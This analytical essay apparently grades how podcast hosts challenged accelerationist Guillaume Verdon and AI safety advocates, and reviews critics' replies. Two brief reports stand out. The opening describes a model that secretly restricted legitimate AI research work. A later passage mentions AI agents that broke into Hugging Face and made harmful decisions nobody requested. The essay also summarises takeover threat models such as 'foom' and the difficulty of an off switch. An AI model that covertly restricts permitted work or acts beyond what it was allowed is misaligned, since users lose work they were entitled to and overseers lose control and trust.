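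Verdon also said that Anthropic was building an all-powerful AI that "the market" does not want, but investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. He could reply that they were paying for its coding tools, but in that case the market is still supporting the project he fears. He also accused Fable of "literally sabotaging" knowledge about machine learning. Anthropic had in fact secretly limited the model's usefulness for some AI research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes outrage from every part of the AI community, though it notes that the policy officially targeted only the development of the most advanced language models. Verdon did not mention that Anthropic had already withdrawn the policy by 10 June, which Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

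### People who do not want a successor

Hsu's best question was about people who accept that evolution may favour something smarter than humans but don't care how good that successor is if humans disappear. "Nothing can compensate me for that," he said on their behalf. Verdon replied that everyone is biased towards their own genes and ideas, and that people should look at the whole system from outside. He said he wanted a morality that does not depend on what a mind is made of, then lost his thread and asked Hsu what the question had been.

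Hsu thought he had "addressed it a little bit", asked what value a silicon mind would have for humans, and then returned to the objection, saying these people would want a veto if the "little ape-like thing" were going to disappear. Verdon answered with "accelerate or die", the slogan in the title of Lonsdale's episode. He argued that species change even without machines, so nobody can preserve humanity exactly as it is.

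That is true, but few people ask for it. Parents can accept that their distant descendants will be very different from them and still object to being left with no descendants. Verdon's reply makes gradual change and replacement sound like the same thing. He answered more directly when he listed ways humans might keep up, such as implants or AI-assisted genetic engineering, but he also expected fully artificial beings and said he was at peace with every path.

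He also claimed, without giving figures, that accelerationists have "a literal evolutionary advantage" and that pessimists remove themselves from the gene pool. Hsu later joked that anyone who disagrees can join the Amish. The Amish reject much of modern technology, but their families are so large that their population doubles about every 20 years, so they are reproducing faster than almost anyone in San Francisco.

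Hsu's other real objection was about risk. Verdon had argued that safety advocates want to "kill variance", and that free markets discover more because many people explore in different directions. Hsu suggested that safety advocates would accept as much variety as possible if the chance of a disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon said nobody can have both, because breakthroughs are extreme events too.

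But people make it all the time. Medical regulators let companies test thousands of strange new drugs but stop the trials that start to harm patients. Investors in start-ups can lose only what they put in. Verdon's picture of many explorers depends on the others carrying on when one falls off a cliff, but an AI catastrophe might kill them all. Hsu said "Yep" and moved on.

At other times Hsu argued Verdon's case himself, saying that controlling AI would require a world government, since even Singapore could otherwise win the race, and that whoever ran this government would control everybody. This argument leaves out treaties and inspections, which countries have used to limit nuclear and chemical weapons without creating a world government, although some have cheated. Similar limits on AI might fail too, but Hsu never asked Verdon to consider them.

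### Doom narratives and a pause

Greer led most of the closing conversation. After Verdon said that safety advocates were bringing about their own nightmare by obsessing over it, Greer said, "I definitely agree," and suggested that the world needs more positive stories, including science fiction. He later unintentionally raised a counterexample when he pointed out that AI does not turn out well in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Verdon had named among his favourite films. Verdon said the film had got him into science fiction, so a pessimistic story about AI had helped to make him an optimist.

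Greer also asked whether Verdon would want China to continue or stop if America stopped developing the most advanced AI. Verdon did not say, replying instead that even if the two countries agreed to pause, they would secretly carry on because there was too much to gain. Cheating is a serious worry, but how much is possible depends on how easily each side can detect it. Verdon had said earlier that the supply of nuclear reactors to power AI chips would limit the industry's growth, and building reactors on that scale is hard to hide.

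He then objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He said the weapons are "totally destructive" and have no use, whereas intelligence creates order. Yet he went on to argue that the most stable outcome is one in which no side is much stronger than another, a position Greer summed up as "A good guy with a good AI." This is the usual argument for nuclear deterrence, and people who accept it think the weapons do have a use.

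| Verdon's claim | What the interviewer did next | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dwelling on an AI catastrophe makes it likelier | Hsu turned to the physics of complex systems | 0 |
| Current models have little interest in persisting | Hsu turned to humans merging with AI | 0 |
| Humanity has to change or die out | Hsu returned to the objection after a partial answer | 3 |
| Reducing variance prevents breakthroughs | Hsu raised the risk of disaster once | 2 |
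| Controlling AI means a world government | Hsu set out the argument himself | 0 |
| Anthropic's trouble shows that concentrating AI backfires | Hsu remarked on how many people in Berkeley fear AI | 0 |
| Pessimists are creating their own nightmare | Greer agreed | 0 |
| For now, no regulation of AI is best | Greer joked about making Verdon an American | 0 |
| America and China would not honour a pause | Greer supplied a slogan | 0 |

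Hsu and Greer objected to two of these nine claims. Fridman had objected to ten of fourteen, although he was also a friendly host. Hsu introduced both of his objections as things other people would say, which let him raise them without giving up his own view.

### What has changed since December 2023

Verdon told Hsu that a debate needs a thesis, an antithesis and then a synthesis, and that he had come to Berkeley for the synthesis. He said he wanted people to challenge him and offered to debate anyone one-on-one, though he had refused to debate Dwarkesh Patel in 2023.

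| Subject | With Fridman, December 2023 | With Hsu, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Liability and the market instead of heavy rules | Perhaps some rules eventually, but none for now |
| Centralisation | The best balance is in the middle, but e/acc pushes one way | "A balance is important", with few decisions made at the top |
| Measure of progress | Energy use | Usable energy captured, and how long a civilisation lasts |
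| Main danger | A cartel of AI companies backed by government | The same, with Anthropic as the leading example |
| Rights for machines | Free speech for language models | Free speech, and a human culture that supports machines' persistence |

Verdon's case for open-source AI and his belief that growth follows from thermodynamics have hardly changed. His view on centralisation has softened less than he made it sound. He said he used to be "all about just pure decentralization", but he had already described the ideal as somewhere in the middle in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. He conceded a little more on regulation, comparing a good rule to the Federal Reserve's control of interest rates, one simple setting that leaves everything else to companies. He did not propose a setting for AI, and nobody asked him for one.

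Verdon was more open than before about his online persona. He told Greer that he had deliberately taken the extreme opposite of the prevailing view, even if his own opinions lay somewhere in between. People who took his posts literally were partly reacting to a tactic. E/acc also began as a joke. In March 2023 he said that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit", according to diyhpl.us. He now presents e/acc as a complete moral framework derived from physics.

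Verdon plans to set out that framework in peer-reviewed papers with people from Friston's laboratory. Reviewers could then ask him to state his assumptions and say which observations would prove him wrong, which neither Hsu nor Greer did.

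## The replies AI safety advocates published

AI safety advocates wrote and recorded a great deal about e/acc, but they mostly replied to essays, posts on X or the movement as a whole, and seldom to a particular interview. Patel's reply to Andreessen, for example, addressed Andreessen's 2023 essay rather than his interviews with Fridman and Harris.

Two of the most persistent critics were Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, and Liron Shapira, who started the podcast Doom Debates in mid-2024. Shapira's *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) republished an argument he had with Verdon and Bayeslord two years earlier. The clearest reply to a single podcast interview is his episode *Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims* (2024), in which he plays an interview from another show and answers it passage by passage. It responds to a partner at Andreessen's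 firm, not to Verdon or Andreessen.

| Reply | Form | What it answers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira against the e/acc founders | Live debate on X, later a podcast | E/acc in general | September 2023; republished 30 December 2025 |
| Mowshowitz on Verdon | Essay | The Forbes article and Verdon's posts | Early December 2023 |
| Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter | Short items | Posts on X and Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying | January 2024 |
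| Mowshowitz on Verdon's debate with Connor Leahy | Essay with timed notes | One recording | Early 2024 |
| Doom Debates on Casado | Reaction episode | One podcast interview | 31 July 2024; reissued 21 May 2026 |

Some effective altruists doubted they should reply at all. In one online discussion, a participant who had leaned towards ignoring e/acc began to reconsider after the chief executive of the software company Notion and the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator adopted the label. The participant thought silence might slow the movement's growth but would also leave undecided people without a good counterargument.

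### Mowshowitz on Verdon

Mowshowitz published his essay within a week of the Forbes article and about three weeks before Fridman's interview with Verdon. He accused Verdon of supporting actions that Mowshowitz expects to kill everyone, and he also criticised the way e/acc argues. He called the movement a "Waluigi" to effective altruism, after the spiteful counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. He thought it had simply inverted its opponents' position and then demanded that everyone choose between acceleration and "decel". He objected that he, Yudkowsky and most people who fear AI support nuclear power and nearly every other technology far more strongly than the public does.

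That is a good answer to the label, but it does not address Verdon's arguments about markets and thermodynamics. Mowshowitz also worked mainly from short posts, and Verdon later told John Greer that he had deliberately taken an extreme position online. The Fridman interview was much better evidence of Verdon's views. In it he expressed hopes for people on other planets, which fits badly with the charge that he is content for humanity to die out. A reply to the interview could have tested the charge against those hopes.

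Mowshowitz did not write a reply to Fridman's interview with Verdon in the weeks when it would have been most useful. His newsletter has a regular section on podcasts and talks, but the interview does not appear in that section in *AI #45*, *AI #46* or *AI #48*. The section covers the roboticist Eric Jang in *AI #45*, the first issue after the interview; talks from an alignment workshop in *AI #46*; and Sam Altman and the novelist David Brin in *AI #48*, of 18 January.

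The newsletter did answer e/acc's general arguments. In *AI #46* Mowshowitz distinguished four positions:

- all technology should move faster, including AI
- all technology except AI should move faster
- all technology should move more slowly
- progress in general is a fine thing to praise, but the only rules worth fighting are those on AI

He put himself in the second group and complained that accelerationists treat it as the third. He also suspected that many of them belong in the fourth, and cited an observation that Verdon never seems to call for faster housebuilding. His complaint is fair, but his suspicion is less fair to Verdon, since the goals Fridman read out to Verdon included nuclear power and space travel.

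In *AI #45*, Mowshowitz collected replies to a post on X that compared fear of AI with the hostility that coffee faced for centuries. The post made Andreessen's argument about past panics with a different example. The journalist Matthew Yglesias pointed out that technology can be beneficial in general without every technology being safe. David Dalrymple argued that Charles II was right to see coffeehouses as a threat to his family's hold on power, even though coffee was harmless enough to drink. The king tried to close England's coffeehouses in 1675 because he feared that they would help people conspire against the Crown, and 13 years later a group of English lords invited a Dutch prince to invade and take the throne.

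Mowshowitz's harshest criticism that month was of Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had told the House of Lords in writing that AI models were no longer "black boxes", because "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". This was false. Researchers had made progress in interpretability but could not explain in general why a large model gave the answers it did. Mowshowitz called the statement deliberate fraud and wrote that he wanted someone in prison for it. He withdrew the remark about prison on 17 January, after someone highlighted it in a viral post, but stood by the accusation. In *AI #48* he added that the firm had earlier told the White House the same thing. The repetition makes an honest mistake less likely, but it does not prove that whoever wrote the statement knew it was wrong.

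Mowshowitz engaged with Verdon at length only after Verdon had debated Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. The moderator hardly intervened, and the two men spent most of the first two hours on Verdon's views. Mowshowitz took notes with timestamps so that he could answer what Verdon had actually said. His opinion of Verdon became more complicated, and he now described three versions of him. The first was reasonable and asked excellent questions, many of which lacked good answers. The second made much bolder claims, and Verdon often switched between the two. The third was the abusive character on X, who did not appear in the debate.

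Mowshowitz also noticed that Verdon had clearly admitted, at least once, that he valued things other than energy and growth for their own sake. This admission weakens the December essay's account of him, and it took a long conversation with a persistent opponent to draw it out.

The goodwill did not last, and Verdon later accused Leahy of grandstanding and calling for violence. Leahy had been explaining that civilised competition depends on the state's monopoly on force, a standard idea in political theory. Mowshowitz thought raising the subject was a tactical mistake but saw no threat in it. He was glad to have analysed the debate once and saw no need to do so again. Replying properly to a recording of several hours takes days, and the other side may ignore the reply.

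### Shapira's debate with the founders

Shapira argued with the founders on X in September 2023, three months before Fridman's interview. He republished the argument as a podcast lasting 3 hours 53 minutes. He spent more than an hour on other e/acc supporters before Verdon joined, just after Bayeslord.

The chapter titles show that the discussion was fairly technical. It began with "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself too fast for anyone to react. Later chapters cover hardware limits, the difficulty of building an off switch, and whether a dangerous AI could fit into a 10-megabyte computer virus. One chapter is about chaos theory and the limits of prediction, so Shapira had already heard a version of the argument that Verdon later used against Fridman's question about p(doom).

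His new introduction is unfair to his opponents. He says they think AI doom is unlikely because their rule that new technology is always worth accelerating allows no exceptions. Some e/acc supporters may reason like that, but people who bring up hardware, delays in the physical world and the limits of forecasting give specific reasons why a takeover would be hard.

Another chapter is titled "The 5% Probability of Doom by GPT-5". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and humanity survived, but this is weak evidence about whether the figure was sensible, because a 5 percent chance of doom implies a 95 percent chance of survival.

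Shapira says Verdon has been "too chicken" to debate him since. But Verdon debated Leahy a few months later and has since offered to debate anyone. He may have been avoiding Shapira in particular, possibly for reasons other than fear.

### Shapira's reply to Martin Casado

Martin Casado is a computer scientist who sold a networking company for more than a billion dollars before joining Andreessen Horowitz. He gave the original interview to Nathan Labenz, the critic from the Moment of Zen panel, on Labenz's podcast. Shapira reissued his reaction to it in Doom Debates' *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities* (2026) and said his own claims from 2024 had been ageing well. The reissue is the same recording of 2 hours 37 minutes under a more triumphant title, and none of its chapters reviews which predictions came true.

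Casado's central objection to fears of superintelligence is that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe". Shapira takes him to mean that no computer could model the world well enough to become a superhuman engineer. Shapira defines intelligence differently, as the ability to find rare, valuable solutions among an enormous number of possibilities. Shapira has the better argument on this point, because an engineer can design a sound bridge without simulating every atom in it, so an AI would not need a perfect model of the world to outperform people.

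The passage on self-driving cars is a clearer example of how a reaction episode works. Casado recalled that when he arrived at Stanford, the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun won a government competition by sending a driverless van 1,200 miles, and people thought the problem was solved. Twenty years and nearly $100 billion later, he said, the economics of a driverless ride were still three times worse than Uber's. He concluded that an impressive demonstration does not quickly become a viable business.

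Shapira played this in full and answered the point about cost. He argued that the comparison would not hold for long, because the driver accounts for roughly 60 percent of the cost of an Uber ride and a reliable self-driving car would remove most of that. He expected such cars within a couple of years. He granted that people often get excited a decade too early, but thought a decade's delay mattered little if the eventual result was human extinction.

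He did not check the story about the race. Thrun's team won in 2005 with a modified Volkswagen SUV, on a desert course of about 132 miles that was closed to other traffic. Casado's version makes this early success sound much closer to a working taxi than it was. Going from an empty desert to a busy city was always going to take a long time, so the delay is weaker evidence that AI progress generally disappoints.

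Shapira mentioned the human support team and quality checks that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has to pay for, but he treated them as a temporary expense. He left out the cost of the vehicles and their sensors, which could offset some of the savings on drivers. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver when he recorded the episode, and by spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 rides a week. That supports his forecast that the cars would work, but it does not show whether they are cheaper than Uber.

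Casado next said that language models "basically do kernel smoothing" and so give "the average response". Kernel smoothing is a statistical method that estimates a value by averaging nearby data points. The comparison has some basis, because one component of a language model combines its internal representations of words by taking weighted averages. But averaging those representations is different from averaging people's answers, and the model does a lot of other processing. Shapira made roughly this point when he said that many layers of computation make the system qualitatively different. He added that a picture drawn from a five-sentence description is a new scene, not an average of old ones.

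He was much less fair about Casado's motives. He claimed that "kernel smoothing" was code for "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for language models, and jokingly compared it to a racist's coded language. Casado had not said "stochastic parrot", and the joke encouraged listeners to dislike him without showing that he was wrong.

Shapira also misrepresented what Casado said about work. Casado had said that AI was succeeding at creating content and forming emotional connections with people, but that he had not yet seen it work as a "general knowledge worker". Shapira mocked him for treating emotion as easy and knowledge work as hard. But Casado had called the emotional connection new and exciting, not easy, and he was describing what he saw in the AI companies he had studied full-time for three years, evidence that Shapira never addressed. Shapira had a stronger case against Casado's next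 step, which was to generalize from "I haven't seen it yet" to a rule about how the universe tends to work.

They came closest to a central point of disagreement over what Casado calls heavy tails. In his example, most web searches repeat common queries, but most distinct queries are rare. He inferred that most new tasks for a general system will be exceptions, for which past data is little help. Shapira explained the idea with incomes, where a few billionaires earn vastly more than everybody else. That heavy tail consists of extreme values, whereas Casado meant a huge variety of unusual cases. A more direct answer is that nearly every long request to a language model is unique, and the models handle many of them well because rare cases have a lot in common with familiar ones.

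On the whole, Shapira gave Casado a reasonable hearing. He called Casado smart and capable, recommended the original interview, let him speak at length and twice admitted that his own summary might be wrong. But Casado could not interrupt when Shapira got him wrong, and does not appear to have replied to the episode.

In *a16z partner Martin Casado*, a commentary for Fortune, Casado (2024) asked governments to base AI policy on evidence and not on "existential angst". The commentary appeared less than three weeks after Andreessen told Joe Rogan about alarming meetings in Washington. In a later conversation with The Generalist, Casado was still sceptical of discussing AI in terms of AGI, but he thought AI coding could become a multitrillion-dollar opportunity.

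Shapira's claims have held up better than Casado's on the questions that events have tested. AI agents can now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had left open for decades. Nobody could have found those proofs by averaging existing answers. Casado was not completely wrong about a general AI knowledge worker, since he had allowed that one might come eventually, but he had expected no step change.

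Shapira also took fewer risks in his forecast. He said the last pieces of superhuman AI might arrive in two months, two years, 20 years or even longer, a range so broad that it is hard to prove wrong. His more specific forecasts have sometimes been wrong. The chapter list for his interview on The Bayesian Conspiracy, another podcast, includes his "failed unemployment forecast".

### Who heard the replies

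The data are too thin to show how many people heard an original interview and then a reply to it. The same chapter list lists Doom Debates at "30,000 watch hours and growing", but it is unclear whether that was a month's total or the total for the show's whole history. There are no dated figures for the interviews with Verdon, Andreessen or Casado to compare it with. YouTube's view count for each video keeps rising for years, includes people who leave early, and excludes podcast-app listeners.

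If about 10,400 people played Fridman's nearly three-hour interview with Verdon to the end, their combined playing time was roughly 30,000 hours. Most subscribers skip most episodes, but 10,400 people would have been only about one in 300 of the more than three million subscribers Fridman's YouTube channel had at the time.

Shorter material can reach many more people than either. The post about coffee had more than 800,000 views when Mowshowitz answered it in the middle of a very long newsletter. The line about prison may have been his most widely shared that month. People who saw only the viral post would have learned that a safety advocate wanted to jail an investor, but probably not that he had taken it back or what the firm had got wrong.

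Even a popular reply may not reach the people who heard the original claim. Podcast apps deliver new episodes to a show's subscribers, so Fridman's subscribers do not automatically receive Shapira's show. Links also tend to go only from the reply to the original. Shapira linked to Labenz's interview with Casado, but someone who starts with that interview will find the reply only if Labenz adds a link or an algorithm suggests it. Listeners who then want another two and a half hours on the same subject are likely to be people who already doubted the guest.

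The critics' own aims may narrow their audience further. Doom Debates asks for donations and says its mission is to make the public aware of "imminent extinction" from AI, so it has an incentive to favour alarming conclusions, much as an investor's show has an incentive to favour hopeful ones. Shapira, the host, is open about this, and told The Bayesian Conspiracy that "fearmongering gets a bad rap". Listeners who came to e/acc for optimism may not stay long with a host who says this.

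Shapira has tried to reach beyond people who agree with him. Doom Debates had released 167 episodes by early June 2026, including a two-hour debate that May with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI even faster. In a February 2026 talk to people learning to communicate AI risk, Shapira covered his audience's demographics and how to find a niche. But one chapter of the Bayesian Conspiracy interview is about why his guests, with one exception, never change their minds.

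Critics were most likely to reach e/acc's followers when they appeared in the same recording as its leaders, because anyone who came to hear Verdon argue with Shapira or Leahy also heard the objections. Verdon could also correct a misreading immediately, which Casado could not do.

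## Why hosts challenge guests or let claims pass

Fridman and Hsu have interviewed AI safety advocates as well as Verdon, so their treatment of the two camps can be compared. A host who sides with e/acc should press safety advocates harder than he pressed Verdon, while one who is gentle by habit should be gentle with both.

### Fridman and Roman Yampolskiy

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can keep control of a superintelligent machine indefinitely. Lex Fridman introduced him as putting p(doom) at 99.99 percent with "many more nines". Their 2-hour-23-minute conversation came out on 2 June 2024, according to the listing for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#431* (2024). In the podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman starts by saying that he expects technology to make the future good, but thinks it would be wrong to ignore the risks.

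Twenty exchanges about AI were substantial enough to grade on the challenge scale.

| Grade | Number | Yampolskiy's claim or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Advanced civilisations always destroy weaker ones |
| 1 | 2 | Perfect verification is impossible; a pause should last until safety tools exist |
| 2 | 6 | No AI so far is safe; nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would kill; defences eventually fail; models have hidden abilities; an honest AI may turn deceptive later; safety research lags behind |
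| 3 | 11 | Loss of meaning; people who want to cause suffering; open source; sudden leaps in ability; AI gaining control of infrastructure; tools becoming agents; machines that doubt themselves; competition between companies; attitudes inside AI companies; who must prove safety; prediction markets |

Fridman objected in 17 of the 20, compared with 10 of 14 for Verdon, so he was no gentler with Yampolskiy, the safety advocate, and may have been somewhat tougher. The subject probably explains some of the difference. He and Yampolskiy spent about an hour and three-quarters almost entirely on AI and its dangers, and a claim that doom is nearly certain invites more objections than a claim that markets usually work.

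Fridman also argued different sides with different guests. He questioned whether markets can be trusted when he interviewed Verdon. Six months later, when Yampolskiy said competition pushes companies to take risks, Fridman defended capitalism and said that building safe systems should be desirable for technology companies. He doubted that a company would create a machine it could not control, because the company could not make money from it (1:22:33). He also recommended the Pessimists Archive, as Andreessen does. An hour into the conversation, Fridman told Yampolskiy that much of his own disagreement was "just playing Devil's Advocate".

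Fridman challenged Yampolskiy's argument against open-source AI. Yampolskiy accepted that open software had usually been safer because many people could test it, but said that AI was changing from a tool into an agent, so releasing it would amount to giving weapons to psychopaths. Fridman replied that current systems were nothing like nuclear weapons, and that researchers could study their faults while the danger was low. Yampolskiy said that each harmless release would make people complacent about the next. Fridman answered that people could change course at the first serious sign of danger, and asked for an example of an intelligent system causing significant damage.

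Yampolskiy had a reasonable reply to the demand for examples. He argued that small accidents work like vaccines, because people carry on after seeing that a dozen deaths did not end the world. Fridman thought the manner of death would matter, since a machine that murdered someone would alarm the public more than a fatal autopilot fault. They had at least established that their disagreement depends on how governments would react, though neither had evidence about that.

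Fridman and Yampolskiy made less progress on sudden leaps in capability. Yampolskiy imagined a nine-month training run in which the model becomes superintelligent after two months, long before anyone tests it. Fridman said engineers would know from the previous model what to expect, and he could not believe that a system that helps people write emails would be followed by one that destroys civilisation. Neither man mentioned that developers can also test a model partway through training, which would weaken Yampolskiy's example.

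Events since then have favoured Yampolskiy's view on agency. Fridman reasonably insisted that GPT-4 lacked it, but he also doubted that existing ways of building and training models could support it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were making harmful decisions that nobody had asked for, though they came nowhere near causing human extinction.

### Arguments and facts

Fridman was much less demanding about facts. Yampolskiy said that whenever a more advanced civilisation had visited a more primitive one, the result was genocide, "every single time". Fridman responded with a joke that Genghis Khan had at least offered people a choice. But in the 1850s, an American fleet with far better weapons forced Japan to open its ports without committing genocide. Yampolskiy could have used the grim history of conquest to warn about unequal power without exaggerating.

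Yampolskiy also said that everybody in charge of safety at the AI companies had gone home. The two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left in May 2024. But Leike soon moved to Anthropic to do similar work, and other companies still had safety teams. Fridman insisted that ordinary engineers worry about safety all the time, but he did not question whether everybody in charge of it had left.

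Fridman did better with cars. When Yampolskiy asked whether anyone would approve a new invention that killed 100,000 Americans a year, Fridman put the number of road deaths at 30,000 to 40,000, which is about right. When Yampolskiy cited prediction market forecasts of AGI within two years, Fridman asked how AGI was defined and what experts had forecast about self-driving cars. He had studied drivers and automated vehicles at MIT. This suggests that expertise matters, and that he lets more claims pass in subjects such as thermodynamics because he does not have a better figure ready.

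### Fridman and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Fridman's March 2023 interview with Yudkowsky followed a similar pattern. Fridman made a case for opening GPT-4 to outside researchers, which Yudkowsky thought would be catastrophic, and this scores at least 2. Later Yudkowsky argued that a system trained to predict human writing need not be human inside, much as an actress can play somebody unlike herself. Fridman suggested that the writing itself carries something deeply human, and he returned to the point after Yudkowsky's answer, so this exchange scores 3. A question about how anyone would recognise general intelligence scores only 1.

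The least successful part was a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a box by aliens who think much more slowly than he does. Yudkowsky wanted Fridman to work out for himself why a fast mind might take control and how little its makers could do about it. Fridman struggled to answer, and the exchange dragged on. Some of Yudkowsky's supporters complained that Fridman kept changing the subject just as Yudkowsky was approaching his main point.

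Verdon's critics could make the opposite complaint, that Fridman let Verdon leave difficult answers unfinished by changing the subject. A host protecting e/acc would have had no reason to do the same to Yudkowsky's supporters, so a general habit of moving on is a better explanation.

### Hsu and two safety researchers

Hsu interviewed Verdon and two safety researchers for the same documentary. One of the researchers, Jesse Hoogland, runs Timaeus, which uses mathematics related to statistical physics to study how neural networks learn. The other, Richard Ngo, worked at Google DeepMind and then at OpenAI, where his job was to think about the future, and now does independent research. Hsu was friendly to both researchers. The table covers only Hsu's questions, because a colleague took over later in each recording.

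| Grade | Hoogland's claims | Ngo's claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody can guarantee an AI's goals; p(doom) is 10 to 90 percent; developers do not understand their models | Biological humans will not stay in charge forever; milder warnings lead to the wrong remedies |
| 1 | Rapid change is dangerous in itself | None |
| 2 | Better understanding helps safety most; early safety theorists needed more time; alignment may prove simple | Sam Altman can be earnest or Machiavellian; reliable autonomy is hard to achieve; p(doom) is badly defined |
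| 3 | Safety research has already achieved a lot; people need a say over their successors; theory could offer some guarantees | "Tail risk" is the wrong idea; most people's lives might not change much |

Hsu objected to 11 of these 17 claims, but to only two of the six he personally answered in the Verdon interview. The numbers are small, and another reader would grade some exchanges differently. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that sympathy affected him more than it affected Fridman.

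Hsu's comments to the safety researchers about his own views are stronger evidence. After formally ending the interview with Hoogland, he said that his p(doom) was "probably about the same as yours", although he felt more excited about the future, according to Manifold. Hoogland had just given a range of 10 to 90 percent, so Hsu thought there was at least a substantial chance of catastrophe. Yet when Verdon later joked that people who fear AI have an anxiety disorder, Hsu agreed that most of them do.

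Hsu could also have used Hoogland's interview to challenge Verdon. In 2023 Verdon had argued against people who fear AI by telling the story of the physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. When Hoogland compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction, Hsu recalled the same calculation, which was done at Berkeley, and agreed that nobody was close to being able to do a similar one for AI. Hsu, a physicist, therefore knew the best reply to Verdon's argument, so a lack of expertise does not explain his leniency.

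Hsu also explored Hoogland's fears more than he tested the argument behind them. Hoogland explained that developers shape an AI's goals through training rather than writing them directly, and that different sets of goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but diverge in a new situation. Hsu called this a "very defensible argument" and turned to Hoogland's feelings, asking him several times to describe his "dread". Hoogland said dread had brought him into the field, but curiosity mattered more once he was there, and he seldom took the dread home. His answers were interesting but did not help a sceptical listener decide whether he was right. Hsu could have asked for an example of a model whose goals had diverged in this way.

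The best exchange also came after the formal goodbye. Hsu said that nobody could prove anything about minds far beyond human understanding, as he had told Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares 15 years earlier. Hoogland described a proposal associated with the researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two AIs argue for and against a claim and mathematicians try to prove that honesty is the stable outcome of the game. Researchers would then use other theory to estimate how close training has come to that outcome. Developers would never be certain, but they could become more confident by using more computing power. Hsu conceded that this was plausible. His training helped both men because he could object precisely and recognise a good answer.

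In his conversation with Ngo, published by Manifold, Hsu sometimes argued for caution himself. He said he did not want machines that think better than he does, and described the case against AI companies as "tail risk", a small chance of a very bad outcome. Ngo rejected this framing because it assumes that life otherwise goes on as normal, whereas he expects AI to make the world very strange, for better or worse. Hsu explained that he uses the milder framing for audiences such as generals, who would dismiss anything more extreme as fantasy.

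Ngo replied that a milder warning can lead to the opposite of the right remedy. Governments warned mainly about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons might respond by concentrating power. That could make things worse if the real danger is an AI seizing control, because power would already be in one place. This is a serious problem for safety advocates who adapt their message to the audience, and it resembles Verdon's worry about centralisation. Hsu returned to how soon AI would change people's lives.

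Hsu was more protective of Altman. He disclosed that Altman was an early investor in one of his start-ups and said he always "reflexively" defends him. When Ngo described Altman as having an earnest mode and a Machiavellian one, Hsu agreed but argued that any leader has to be Machiavellian at times. The investment may explain his defense of Altman, though Hsu also said that running a company and helping to run a university had taught him the same lesson about leaders.

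### Balance within an episode and across a series

Both hosts can fairly say they interviewed people on both sides. Fridman interviewed Yudkowsky, Andreessen, Verdon and Yampolskiy within 15 months. Hsu's Manifold series, *Dreamers and Doomers*, is named after both camps, and Ngo appeared in it six episodes before Verdon.

This kind of balance mostly benefits people who listen to the whole series. Somebody who found Verdon's episode through a clip would have heard Hsu agree with him about anxious "doomers" without learning that Hsu's own p(doom) was similar to Hoogland's. Hosts could reduce the problem with little effort by asking each guest to respond to the best objection from an earlier guest. Fridman did something close to this when he read Verdon the work of Bengio and Hendrycks.

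In 2023, the writer and podcaster Coleman Hughes invited Yudkowsky, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson onto a single episode. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson recalls that the alliances kept shifting, with two of the guests sometimes siding against the third. When guests disagree like this, the host does not have to think of every objection. But all three accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong, so a listener would not have heard the e/acc position from anyone who held it.

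Safety advocates have also benefited from friendly shows. In February 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast whose audience of technology investors was much like that of the shows that welcomed Verdon. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, were not AI specialists and mostly asked him to explain why he expected everybody to die. The episode spread so widely that volunteers transcribed it.

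Dwarkesh Patel, who had answered Andreessen in writing, showed that a long interview can challenge a guest more. He asked Yudkowsky that spring whether a pause would look like crying wolf, since current systems were not yet dangerous. Yudkowsky said nobody claimed they were. Patel then asked why campaigners should not save the public's attention for GPT-6. The exchange rates a 3 and took less than a minute.

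### Fridman's reasons and his critics' complaints

Fridman has long presented empathy as central to his interviews. He tries to understand how guests see the world and to "steelman" positions, or state them in their strongest form. He told Yampolskiy that he wanted to challenge his ideas and "explore them together". On this view, a host who attacks too early makes the guest defensive and gets a worse explanation.

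Yudkowsky told Fridman that he would rather people describe his actual views accurately than improve them. His worry is reasonable because a charitable host may remove the part of a theory that most needs defending. Hsu did this to the safety advocates' case by using the phrase "tail risk", and only Ngo's persistence restored the missing part. Verdon, who benefits from sounding moderate, had much less reason to correct a generous summary.

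Fridman also lets claims pass when the subject isn't technology. In early 2024, the year after he interviewed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he spoke with Omar Suleiman, a Palestinian American imam. He spent the first 27 minutes asking short, open questions and reading out a statement Suleiman had written. Suleiman made many contested claims in that time about Israel's conduct and American news coverage, and according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Fridman objected to none of them. Sympathy with e/acc cannot explain this leniency, which was greater than any he showed Verdon on AI. Perhaps he finds it harder to challenge somebody who is describing the deaths of relatives than to argue about hypothetical machines.

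Some critics consider this naive or self-serving. In Business Insider in 2023, Julia Black described Fridman's show as a safe space for an "anti-woke" technology elite. The gradings only partly support that charge, since Fridman objected to most of Verdon's arguments about AI. The charge better fits how Fridman handled Verdon's factual claims and how much of the interview went to Verdon's life story and tastes.

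Fridman can also be persistent when he cares about an outcome. In January 2025 he repeatedly urged Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to consider a compromise with Vladimir Putin. Many Ukrainians thought Fridman was being naive, but he was clearly willing to annoy an important guest.

### Access to guests

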